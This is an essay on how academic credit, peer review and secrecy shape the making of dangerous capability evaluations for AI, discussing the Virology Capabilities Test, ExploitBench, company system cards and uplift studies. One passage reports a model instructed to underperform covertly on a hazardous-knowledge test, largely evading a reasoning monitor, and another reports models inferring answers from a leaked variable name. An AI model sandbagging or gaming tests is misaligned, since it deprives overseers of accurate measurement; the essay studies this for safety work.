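# How academic publication norms shape the supply of dangerous capability evaluations

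## What is a dangerous capability evaluation, and why is part of it often secret?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as building a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack. Most of the systems tested are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code or operate a computer. AI companies run these evaluations before they release a new model and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs. Government institutes, non-profits and university researchers also build and run them.

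University researchers advance by publishing papers that are new, that others can read and check, and that have passed peer review, in which other specialists criticise a paper before a conference or journal accepts it. Dangerous capability evaluations fit this pattern awkwardly, because much of their value comes from running an old test on a new model, and their makers often have good reason to keep the questions private. Whether this mismatch leads to too few evaluations, or to the wrong ones, depends first on what the work involves.

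### From a proposal to a routine

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and various universities and non-profits gave the idea its standard form in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). By "extreme" they meant harm on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. They distinguished dangerous capability evaluations, which measure what a model is able to do, from "alignment evaluations", which measure what it is inclined to do. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues bad goals of its own. They listed nine such capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation (a model copying itself and acquiring resources). They intended the results to inform decisions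 about whether to train a model, whether and how to release it, what to tell outsiders, and how tightly to guard it.

A year later Mary Phuong, one of the co-authors, and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned part of that list into tests. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and the ability to reason about themselves. It found no strong dangerous capabilities, only early warning signs.

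That finding is now out of date. Companies now publish a system card with each major model, a document that reports its tests and risks, and the recent ones are less comforting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical", the company's top level of concern, for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model. Fable is the public version, with extra safeguards, and Mythos is available only to vetted users. The card concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon.

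### Four kinds of test

The cheapest kind of evaluation to run is a question set, a benchmark in which software puts the same questions to each model and scores the answers. Companies use question sets to flag models that may need stricter safeguards. OpenAI picks an "indicative threshold" for its biology sets, generally a score that strong human experts reach, and flags models that pass it. Astra passed three of the four thresholds related to helping novices. OpenAI applied the "High" safeguards as a precaution, but acknowledged that laboratory studies might later change the conclusion.

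Agent tasks come closer to the work an attacker would do. The model gets a goal, tools and many steps to reach it. In ExploitBench, it gets 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It has to turn each flaw into a working attack, with partial credit for 16 checkable stages. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI combined results like this with expert-led attempts to break well-defended browsers and operating systems, and concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. That conclusion governs how both OpenAI's own staff and its customers may use the model.

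Expert red-teaming doesn't use an answer key. Specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then grade what they got. Anthropic asked experts in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence to rate the help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median was 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0, which suggests that the results depend heavily on which experts take part. Anthropic uses these sessions to judge whether a model could stand in for the very few people able to design a novel weapon. It decided that Mythos 5.1 could not, partly because the model's original ideas were weak and it tended to make errors that only an expert would catch.

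An uplift study compares how well people do a risky task, or a safe stand-in for one, with and without AI help. These studies give the most direct evidence on misuse but take the longest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. A result like this could confirm or overturn a classification based on question sets. Anthropic may skip such trials for a model that does not advance the capability frontier, reasoning that the outcome would be unlikely to change its risk assessment.

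### Making one careful test

Even the simplest of these formats takes a lot of work to make. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a question set from the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics.

A dangerous capability evaluation starts with a threat model, an explicit account of who might cause harm and what currently stops them. Here the assumption is that the main obstacle for a would-be attacker in biology is a lack of tacit knowledge, such as how to rescue a failed experiment, rather than a lack of written instructions. Colleagues pass this knowledge on in lab meetings and hallways, and it seldom gets into textbooks. OpenAI works from the same hypothesis. If that hypothesis is wrong, even a well-built test of troubleshooting skill measures the wrong thing.

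Only people with laboratory experience can write such questions. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes recruiting virologists through cold emails and at a scientific society's annual meeting. Recruits needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged nearly six. The paper reports that 68 experts supplied more than 500 questions from their own experience, while a commentary that appeared with the results, AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), puts the number of virologists at 57. Each question presents an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio left out general molecular biology, as well as a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous to write down.

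An easier way to produce questions, used for the biology benchmark ProtocolQA, is to insert an error into a published laboratory protocol and ask the model to find it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* objects that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it is unclear what skill the exercise measures. Epoch AI considers VCT, another biology benchmark, more realistic and harder.

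To validate the questions, other virologists then reviewed and edited each one, with neither side knowing who the other was. Next, people without the expertise tried to answer with the help of web search, and SecureBio threw out any question they could get right. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image, so at least a third of the submissions were removed. Problems can still surface after validation. SecureBio later noticed a few cases where AI models consistently disagreed with the official answer, and it is not obvious which is right. OpenAI found a fault in a different test, on protein binding. The test was meant to hide how many of five candidates were correct, but some versions of the model worked it out from a variable whose name contained "single_true". Staff discovered this by reading the transcripts, and OpenAI has since retired the test.

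For a human baseline, 36 virologists answered questions they had not written or reviewed, in areas they had named as their strengths. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole set and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had been given.

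The experts' low average is partly due to strict scoring. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. Someone tossing a coin for each statement would succeed at most one time in sixteen. The average is also low because virologists disagree with each other. The answer key records what a few of them agreed on, and SecureBio admits that individual experts were worse at identifying this consensus than it had expected, while the models were surprisingly good at it. "Better than 94% of virologists" is therefore a slightly narrower claim than it sounds. The models are better at giving the answer that a small panel of virologists would settle on, which is useful in the lab but is only part of a virologist's job.

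Elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, is harder for dangerous capabilities because companies train their models to refuse dangerous questions. In a raw score, refusals look the same as wrong answers. SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its other biology tests. Evaluators correct for refusals in different ways, each defensible, but the resulting scores are not interchangeable. OpenAI reports 55.78% for Astra on VCT, or 63.11% if every refusal counts as correct. SecureBio excludes refused questions and got 57.8% for a pre-release version. For several of its biology tests, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse.

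Someone has to run the test again on every new model. SecureBio keeps a public dashboard that spans more than three years and nine companies. Small changes in procedure can outweigh the differences between models that people care about. When Anthropic updated its software for running VCT, two of its models swapped places. Opus 5 had led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56, and afterwards trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59. Anthropic does not regard the gaps as meaningful, which seems right, so a three-point lead is weak evidence of a real difference. Another developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the text questions and puts the full set at 279, not 322, so its results are not directly comparable with the others.

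The thresholds differ too. Anthropic treats a VCT score as notable once it reaches 22.1%, the experts' average, while OpenAI's threshold is 31%, roughly the level of the best fifth of experts. Both companies' current models score far above both thresholds. VCT can still track progress, but it no longer separates models that need safeguards from models that don't, so someone has to build a harder test.

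### What a score can and cannot establish

When a model completes a task, that is solid evidence that it can do at least that much, and safeguards have to allow for it. A failure is much weaker evidence, because a better method might have brought out the ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from cybersecurity. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of software flaws known as buffer overflows. With better tools and instructions, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt, and all of them when it could try repeatedly. They conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. OpenAI also describes its own 2026 results as a lower bound.

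A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. Although Astra was following instructions, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly.

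Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Two uplift studies from February 2026 are relevant to VCT's construct validity, and they seem at first to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues gave novices VCT questions. Those with internet access alone scored 5.1%, and those who could also use language models scored 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. Hong and colleagues found no comparable benefit in the laboratory. Their participants used a harmless stand-in to attempt a sequence of tasks that models the production of a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it.

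So few people in either group completed the work that the laboratory trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The statistical range for AI's effect runs from a large reduction in the success rate to a rise of more than two and a half times. People with AI help also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, though participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The models dated from mid-2025, which is old for this field. The trial is therefore poor evidence that AI gives no help in the laboratory, but better evidence that VCT scores can't be used to predict laboratory success, since the same models were already outscoring virologists on that test.

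Other limits come from outside the model. A test covers only the routes to harm that its designers thought of, and the danger also depends on how well society is prepared and what other tools an attacker has, as Shevlane and colleagues pointed out early on. A result for one model is also weak evidence about the next. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers who rely on weaker abilities to warn them of dangerous ones are assuming that the weaker abilities will appear first.

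### Why evaluators keep part of a test secret

There are three separate reasons for the secrecy, which people often confuse. One is the information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. The questions and answers can be hazardous, since anyone could use an expert-checked set to train a model in the skill it tests. The results can be hazardous too, because news that an attack is possible may prompt others to try it. Shevlane and colleagues add the techniques for drawing out a dangerous ability, and urge the most caution where these took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to develop. This is uncomfortable for academics, because conferences reward creativity and expertise. Shevlane and colleagues also single out work on producing a dangerous capability that would be good enough for an academic conference, and compare it to "gain-of-function"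 research, in which virologists deliberately give a virus new abilities.

Sometimes an evaluation itself uncovers dangerous information. While OpenAI was measuring Astra's hacking skills, the model found and used two previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI is reporting them to the software's maintainers. Until they fix the flaws, the full record of the evaluation would show readers how to exploit them.

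Contamination is a different problem, and it affects harmless tests just as much. If questions or answers get into a model's training data, the model can score well from memory. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled another from 2024 and used that one to complete the task. OpenAI suspects that prior exposure to flaws inflated the perfect score, and built a second version of the test from flaws that became public only after the model's training data ends. Human subjects can also contaminate a study by looking up the questions. A few of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early on one of the benchmarks.

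The usual defence is a private hold-out set, questions that the makers never publish. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes several of its later benchmarks as non-public. OpenAI's newest biology tests rely on unpublished laboratory measurements, in one case from an academic collaborator. Such a test stays uncontaminated only until the academic publishes the data, and waiting is difficult for someone whose career depends on papers.

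The remaining reason for secrecy is commercial confidentiality. The most useful time to test a model is before its release, when even its existence may be a trade secret. Shevlane and colleagues also saw a safety argument for this secrecy, because a company that learns how strong a rival's next model is may rush its own and spend less time on precautions. Most of this secrecy ends when the model is released, but the helpful-only versions stay with the company and a few chosen testers, so outside researchers can't check the results from those versions.

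SecureBio's *Virology Capabilities Test* (VCT) excludes the worst material, and every technique it covers is used daily in ordinary research. Its makers still regard expert troubleshooting advice as dual-use, meaning that it can serve both good and bad purposes. According to the project's page, organisations with a record in biosecurity or AI safety can request the questions. This is credentialed access, in which the data go only to people who pass a stated check. It deals with the information hazard fairly well but protects less well against contamination, since each new copy is another chance for the questions to leak.

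### How peer review works in machine learning

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which play the role that journals do in most other sciences. The three largest general ones, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each meet once a year. Authors submit a finished, anonymous paper by a fixed deadline. The organisers send it to three or four reviewers, who are unpaid researchers and often have their own papers in the same round. Each reviewer writes a report and scores the paper for qualities such as soundness, originality and importance. The authors have a week or two to reply, the reviewers discuss the paper, and a more senior researcher called an area chair recommends a decision to the organisers. The conferences accept roughly a quarter to a third of submissions. The schedule is too short for the rounds of revision common at journals, so researchers whose paper is rejected usually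 revise it and submit it to the next conference. Many have already posted the paper online by then, so acceptance adds more to their reputation than to their readership. Reviewers rarely rerun experiments and instead judge the text and whatever the authors attach. Some dataset tracks also require the data, but a reviewer of a private test may see only a description and a few sample questions, and then has to trust the authors about the expert checking, the human baseline and the answer key.

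## How does academic credit steer what researchers work on?

Committees that award academic jobs, promotions and grants seldom have time to judge how carefully someone worked, so they look at what the person has published, where it appeared and how often others cite it. Sociologists and economists have studied this reward system since the 1950s, mostly in biology and psychology. Very little of their evidence comes from machine learning, so applying it to dangerous capability evaluations requires some inference.

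### Credit for being first

The sociologist Robert Merton described the basic rule of scientific credit in 1957. Scientists don't own their discoveries the way an inventor owns a patent. Once a result is public, anyone can use it, and the discoverer keeps only "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part", a line that *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) quotes at its head. Under the priority rule, that recognition goes mainly to whoever publishes first.

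Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, explained why rewarding the first scientist to announce a result might suit the public. A funder can't easily see how hard a scientist is working, and has little reason to pay for a discovery the world already has. This rule also brings results into the open, because nobody can claim priority for a finding they have kept to themselves. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) call it "an incentive scheme for disclosure". In an earlier paper, *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985), Dasgupta and David contrasted scientists, who add to a public stock of knowledge, with a "technological community" that earns money from its discoveries and often has reason to keep them private. The same experiment can count as either kind of work, depending on what the experimenter does with the result.

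By this logic, an evaluation that stays inside a company or a government office earns its maker almost no academic credit, even if it changes a decision about safeguards. A partly secret evaluation earns some credit, but less than a public one. Other researchers can cite the paper on VCT, the virology question set, but those who can't get the questions can't build on them, which removes one of the usual sources of later citations.

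Researchers who come second lose less credit than one might expect from the priority rule. Hill and Stein measured this loss in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive hides each deposit until about the time the paper appears, so Hill and Stein could identify 1,611 races in which separate teams had solved the same structure before either could see the other's work. The losing papers were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21% fewer citations, which still left them with 44% of the two papers' combined citations.

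Structural biologists greatly overestimate the penalty for being scooped. In Hill and Stein's survey, they guessed that the scooped paper would get 59% fewer citations than the paper published first. Researchers choose projects based on the penalty they expect, so they may be more reluctant to work on something others have covered than the real penalty justifies. Some caution is warranted, though, because top journals rarely, if ever, accepted papers that had been scooped before submission.

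Two tests of virology skill overlap less than two structures of the same protein, so the penalty for publishing second could be smaller. But the first person to run an existing test on a new model often works for the company that built the model and had access before release. A university researcher who repeats the test afterwards may provide a valuable independent check, but cannot claim credit for being first.

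### What the count leaves out

Candidates for academic jobs need more papers than they used to. Evolutionary biologists hired by the French national research agency CNRS in 2013 had published 22 papers on average, compared with 12.5 for those hired in 2005, according to figures cited in *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016). Paper counts are easy to compare across candidates, but they don't measure how many times someone checked an evaluation's answer key.

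The standard economic model of a reward that covers only part of a job comes from Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose a worker divides effort between two tasks, in amounts t₁ and t₂. The employer can measure only the first and pays a reward of α for each unit of it. The worker bears a cost C(t₁, t₂), which covers time and strain, less any enjoyment of the work. The worker keeps adding effort to the first task until one more unit costs as much as it pays. The second task pays nothing, so the worker does it only for as long as it seems worth doing for its own sake. If the employer then raises the reward for the first task, effort on the second changes at the rate

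dt₂/dα = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

Here C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ describes how much doing more of one task adds to the burden of doing more of the other. The denominator is positive in any ordinary case, so the sign of C₁₂ determines whether effort on the unmeasured task rises or falls. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and the stronger reward raises effort on both.

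An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose the worker's cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − t₂, where the last term is enjoyment of the unpaid task. With a reward of 1, the worker puts 0.67 units of effort into each task. Raising the reward to 1.5 doubles effort on the paid task to 1.33 and halves effort on the unpaid one to 0.33. At a reward of 2, the worker stops doing the unpaid task, even though the enjoyment term hasn't changed.

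For someone who builds evaluations, the measured task is getting papers accepted. The unmeasured task might be a second round of expert review, or reading through transcripts, which is how OpenAI's staff found the flaw in their protein-binding test. Some of this care does help a paper get accepted. For instance, reviewers may ask for a human baseline, which makes it part of the measured task. The concern from the model applies to work that reviewers can't see or don't ask about.

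Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cares about an unmeasurable task should weaken the reward for the measurable one, and sometimes should just pay a flat salary. Universities pay salaries, but researchers compete to get and keep their jobs, and that competition restores the stronger reward for measurable work.

### Speed against care

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, returned to the protein archive to test whether competition makes the work worse. The archive scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data, so the measure of quality doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the paper. For 20,434 structures, they used facts available before the project began to predict how many citations each would attract, then compared promising structures, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th. The promising structures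 were 60% more likely to end up in a race. Teams finished them more than two months sooner, and the structures' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Promising proteins might be harder to solve, so to separate difficulty from haste, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to solve and release a wide range of structures. 19% of these groups' structures have an accompanying paper, compared with 83% of everyone else's. The quality of their structures also fell as the promise of the protein rose, but much less steeply. The difference between the two declines suggests that competition accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.7 standard deviations, and Hill and Stein consider that estimate conservative. The structural-genomics groups also deposited their structures more than a year sooner on average. They tended to work on simpler proteins,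 but they also didn't hold back a finished structure while they wrote a paper.

Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but improving a protein structure usually means starting again with a new crystal. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. Similarly, if the experts who wrote a question set shared a misconception, or nobody tested whether a web search could find the answers, fixing it means going back to the experts.

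In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked researchers to imagine a project on which a rival was either very likely or very unlikely to be working. Structural biologists who imagined a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. Those facing a rival also planned slightly fewer quality checks, by 3.4% on an index of six. The experiment drew 8,237 responses across ten fields, and the pattern was broadly the same in most of them. Computer science was not included, but machine learning has fixed conference deadlines and a stream of new models that many researchers want to test, so rushing is at least as tempting there. The small drop in planned checks is a reason not to assume that rushing does serious harm to quality.

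Rewards can change a field even if no individual scientist responds to them. Smaldino and McElreath showed how by simulating 100 laboratories that never cheat and that test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Each lab starts with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. More effort reduces false positives but slows the lab, and journals accept new findings only if they are positive. Periodically, an old lab closes and a productive one founds a successor, which inherits its methods with small random changes. When effort was free to change, it fell sharply, on average, over 50 runs of a million steps each.

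The collapse occurs because careless labs publish more papers. A lab at the starting level of effort launches a study in about 62% of time steps, and one study in eight gives a positive result, so it publishes about 8 papers per 100 steps. A lab at the lowest level of effort launches a study at every step, and its false-alarm rate is 67%. It publishes 68 papers per 100 steps, of which almost nine in ten are wrong. That is more than eight times as many papers as the first lab publishes, which gives the careless lab more chances to pass on its methods.

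Replication slowed the decline of effort in Smaldino and McElreath's simulated labs but did not stop it. They made half of all studies replications and penalized a lab 100 times the value of a paper whenever one of its findings failed to replicate. Effort still fell to its minimum, because a few careless labs always escaped detection, and those labs had the longest publication lists.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found a coding error in the original. Correcting the error didn't change the original conclusion, but labs in the corrected simulation temporarily took up replication, until nearly every study was one. The replications grew increasingly careless, since a quick one earned the same credit as a thorough one. Once effort had fallen far enough, labs went back to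 careless new findings, which earned more credit. This suggests that if conferences reward reruns of old evaluations but reviewers can't tell thorough reruns from sloppy ones, most of the reruns they get will be sloppy.

The simulation doesn't transfer directly to dangerous capability evaluations, because false alarms are not their most obvious weakness. But Smaldino and McElreath believe their conclusion needs only one of two conditions, either that negative results are harder to publish or that cutting effort increases output. The second plausibly holds for evaluations, since a question set that skips expert review is quicker to make. Smaldino and McElreath admit that they did not test the full range of possible settings, and that many hiring committees try to judge quality. Their real-world evidence comes from 44 reviews of published studies in the social and behavioural sciences from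 1960 to 2011. The average study had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period despite repeated calls for larger samples. That fits their theory, though tight budgets could also explain it.

*Open science and modified funding lotteries* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) presents a more hopeful follow-up model, in which those two reforms can slow the decline. Makers of secret tests would find openness the harder of the two to adopt.

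### When reviewers adapt as well

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, modeled how authors and reviewers respond to each other. They did so because AI systems can now produce a complete, convincing paper with far less effort than it takes to check one. In the model, authors choose between acceptance-oriented work, designed to please reviewers, and exploratory work, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between assessing a paper carefully and looking quickly for outward signs of merit. In both groups, the more rewarding choice becomes more common.

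In their main example, careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of acceptance-oriented ones, and hasty reviewers do the reverse. If an acceptance is worth 1, an author loses 0.2 by writing an exploratory paper and 0.1 by writing an acceptance-oriented one. When all reviewers are careful, an exploratory paper has a net value of 0.45 to its author, against 0.35 for an acceptance-oriented paper. When all are hasty, the exploratory paper's net value is 0.25, against 0.55. Acceptance-oriented papers become the better choice for authors once just over a quarter of reviews are hasty. These papers also add to reviewers' workload, and once more than half of authors write them, haste becomes the better choice for reviewers too.

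The result is two stable states. In the first, careful reviewing and exploratory work reinforce each other, and in the second, hasty reviewing and work aimed at acceptance do. The conference accepts the same share of papers in both, so publication numbers alone would not show that the scientific value per submission falls from 0.65 in the first state to 0.39 in the second. In the second state, an author who switches to exploratory work does worse unless reviewers change as well, and a careful reviewer gives up time for little reward.

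Liu and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not fit them to any real conference. The loss of value follows from their assumption that an accepted acceptance-oriented paper is worth 60% as much as an exploratory one. When they assumed 120% instead, the "bad" state became the better one. Another variation, which matters more for evaluations, let acceptance-oriented authors produce papers twice as fast as others. The good state was then no longer stable, even if every reviewer started out careful, so higher output can outweigh reviewers' preference for better papers.

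### An illustrative calculation of credit per year

Careful evaluations can differ from quick ones by more than a factor of two. Suppose that a public benchmark takes 6 months to make and a careful dangerous capability evaluation takes 18. Give each a 25.3% chance of acceptance, a rate from a machine-learning venue that the next section describes. The durations are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. The expected number of accepted papers per year is then

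(12 ÷ months per project) × share that the authors can publish × chance of acceptance

| Illustrative project | Months | Share publishable | Accepted papers per year | Credit per paper needed to match the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 6 | all | 0.51 | 1× |
| Careful evaluation | 18 | all | 0.17 | 3× |
| Careful evaluation, partly barred by secrecy | 18 | half | 0.08 | 6× |

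An author breaks even on the careful paper only if it brings three times as much credit as the benchmark paper. If secrecy keeps half of such projects from being published, the ones that are published have to bring six times as much.

The acceptance rate does not affect this comparison if it is the same for benchmarks and careful evaluations. If reviewers recognised careful work and accepted it twice as often, the threefold handicap would shrink to a factor of 1.5. To remove the handicap, they would have to accept careful evaluations three times as often as benchmarks. With 25.3% of benchmarks accepted, that means accepting about three-quarters of careful evaluations.

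Resubmission raises both totals but leaves the ratio at three. An author who tries three conferences at these odds has a 58% chance of getting into at least one. The delay may hurt an evaluation more, because the models it covers become outdated while the paper waits. The calculation also assumes that each researcher works on one project at a time. Much of an 18-month evaluation may be spent waiting for experts to reply or for a laboratory trial to finish, and a researcher can work on something else during that time. Counting hours of work instead of months would probably narrow the gap. But a large evaluation has many contributors, and each may get only a small share of the credit.

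Citations could outweigh all of this. OpenAI and Anthropic both report VCT scores for their new models, and such adoption may well help a career more than three ordinary benchmark papers would. But few tests become standard, and their makers can't know in advance which will. A doctoral student who has to find a job in two years may reasonably prefer to write the ordinary papers, which are a safer choice.

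People also do research for reasons other than credit. Stephan and Levin (1996) list three traditional incentives in science: love of the puzzle, interest in priority, and money. Someone who worries about engineered pandemics may build a biology evaluation whatever a hiring committee thinks. In the multitask model, this motivation corresponds to the enjoyment that keeps a worker doing an unpaid task, though a strong enough reward for another task can still crowd out the unpaid one.

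The calculation also leaves out employers who pay for evaluations directly, including AI companies, non-profits and government institutes. Their staff don't need a paper to justify 18 months of work, though many would still like one. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) analyses the conflict that arises when a company hires scientists with a "taste for science", who want to publish findings the company would rather keep from its competitors.

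### Where the reward for novelty helps

Reviewers also want papers to be original, and authors increasingly describe their work that way. Smaldino and McElreath cite a count of abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, in which the words "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "novel" became at least 2,500% more frequent between 1974 and 2014. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility of the biomedical scientific process as a whole* summarizes another model, by Higginson and Munafò. It predicts that researchers who do whatever is best for their careers will spend most of their effort looking for novel results, with studies so small that they have only a 10% to 40% chance of detecting a real effect.

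Papers that are unusual in substance rather than wording get a more mixed reception. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined 661,643 papers from 2001 across every scientific field. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant specialities. By this measure, 89% of the papers had no novelty. Wang and colleagues labelled the top 1% in each field "highly novel" and tracked their citations for 15 years, controlling for field, number of authors and length of the reference list.

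The highly novel papers were riskier than papers with no novelty. Their odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field were 57% higher, but their odds of being in the bottom tenth were also 15% higher. When citations were counted over less than three years, the highly novel papers were less likely than others to be top-cited, and their advantage appeared only from the fourth year. That advantage came from citations in other fields. In their own field, they had no significant advantage even after 15 years. They also appeared in journals with an impact factor, a measure of recent citations per article, 17% lower than that of comparable papers.

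An uplift study that puts novices in a virology laboratory with a chatbot combines fields in this way. If the pattern holds, the readers who value it most may be biosecurity specialists, and they may not cite it until after its authors' next job search. But machine learning moves faster than most fields did in 2001, and its main venues are conferences, so the delay could be shorter.

The preference for originality helps in one respect, by rewarding researchers who build new kinds of tests. They can claim priority for the first benchmark to measure practical troubleshooting in virology, or the first large laboratory trial of AI help. An academic who spots a danger that no existing evaluation covers therefore has a career reason to build one that does, and this may be the most useful effect of academic credit on the field. Researchers get much less credit for a second, harder version of the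 same test, and less still for running it on each new model or correcting its answer key. A researcher who proposes to make the harder successor that VCT now needs has to explain to reviewers what is new about it.

Longer funding can help with tests that are both new and slow to build. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, gives scientists long horizons and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, has short review cycles, fixes deliverables in advance and treats failure harshly when deciding on renewals. The study took 73 life scientists whom HHMI funded in 1993, 1994 and 1995 and tracked their work through 2006, according to an MIT article reposted by the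 blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009).

Azoulay and colleagues weighted a group of similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists to resemble the HHMI group, then compared how each group's output changed over time. The HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved in new directions. Part of the gap may reflect good selection, because HHMI chooses people it expects to do exceptional work, and weighting can correct only for differences that show up in the data. "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished," Azoulay told MIT News. Researchers with that assurance would find it easier to start an 18-month evaluation that might prove unpublishable. But the HHMI scientists used their freedom to explore new directions, and the study gives no reason to think that similar funding would persuade academics to run the same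 test on every new model.

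## Do machine-learning conferences undervalue evaluation work?

NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, is the best-documented case, because some of its organisers concluded in 2021 that it undervalued evaluation work. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021) counted fewer than five accepted papers a year that proposed new datasets, and about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. *Benchmarking (in) AI research*, a later set of slides by Vanschoren, puts the numbers at four and ten, out of 1,903 accepted papers. The slides date these figures to 2021, but the total is closer to the one for 2020 in Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, an independent tally. In either year, these papers made up less than 1% of those accepted.

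### Why so few papers got in

Such a low count could mean that reviewers rejected evaluation papers or that few people wrote them. Vanschoren and Yeung thought both were happening. Researchers had learned to test their methods on a handful of popular datasets, because a record score on one of them helped get a paper accepted. Evaluations on less familiar, real-world data were harder to publish, so the field gave them less credit.

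The conference's rules made this worse. NeurIPS reviewers weren't supposed to know who had written a paper, but a dataset often reveals who made it, for instance through the website that hosts it. The reviewing guidelines suited papers about algorithms, whereas a dataset needs other checks, such as how the data was collected, whether it is biased and whether it will stay available. Vanschoren, an organiser, later recalled that reviewers had rejected most good work on procedural grounds alone, and that most of them didn't know how to review a dataset. This recollection isn't backed by figures, but if it is right, the problem was fairly easy to fix, because a conference can change its procedures in a year.

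Low status would be harder to fix. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people in India, Africa and the United States who were building AI systems for high-stakes uses such as health care. About 92% had seen neglected data problems cause trouble later in a project, yet interviewees described data work as slow, hard to track and poorly rewarded compared with building models. They were practitioners, not conference reviewers, so the study documents the low status of data work but doesn't show that papers were rejected because of it.

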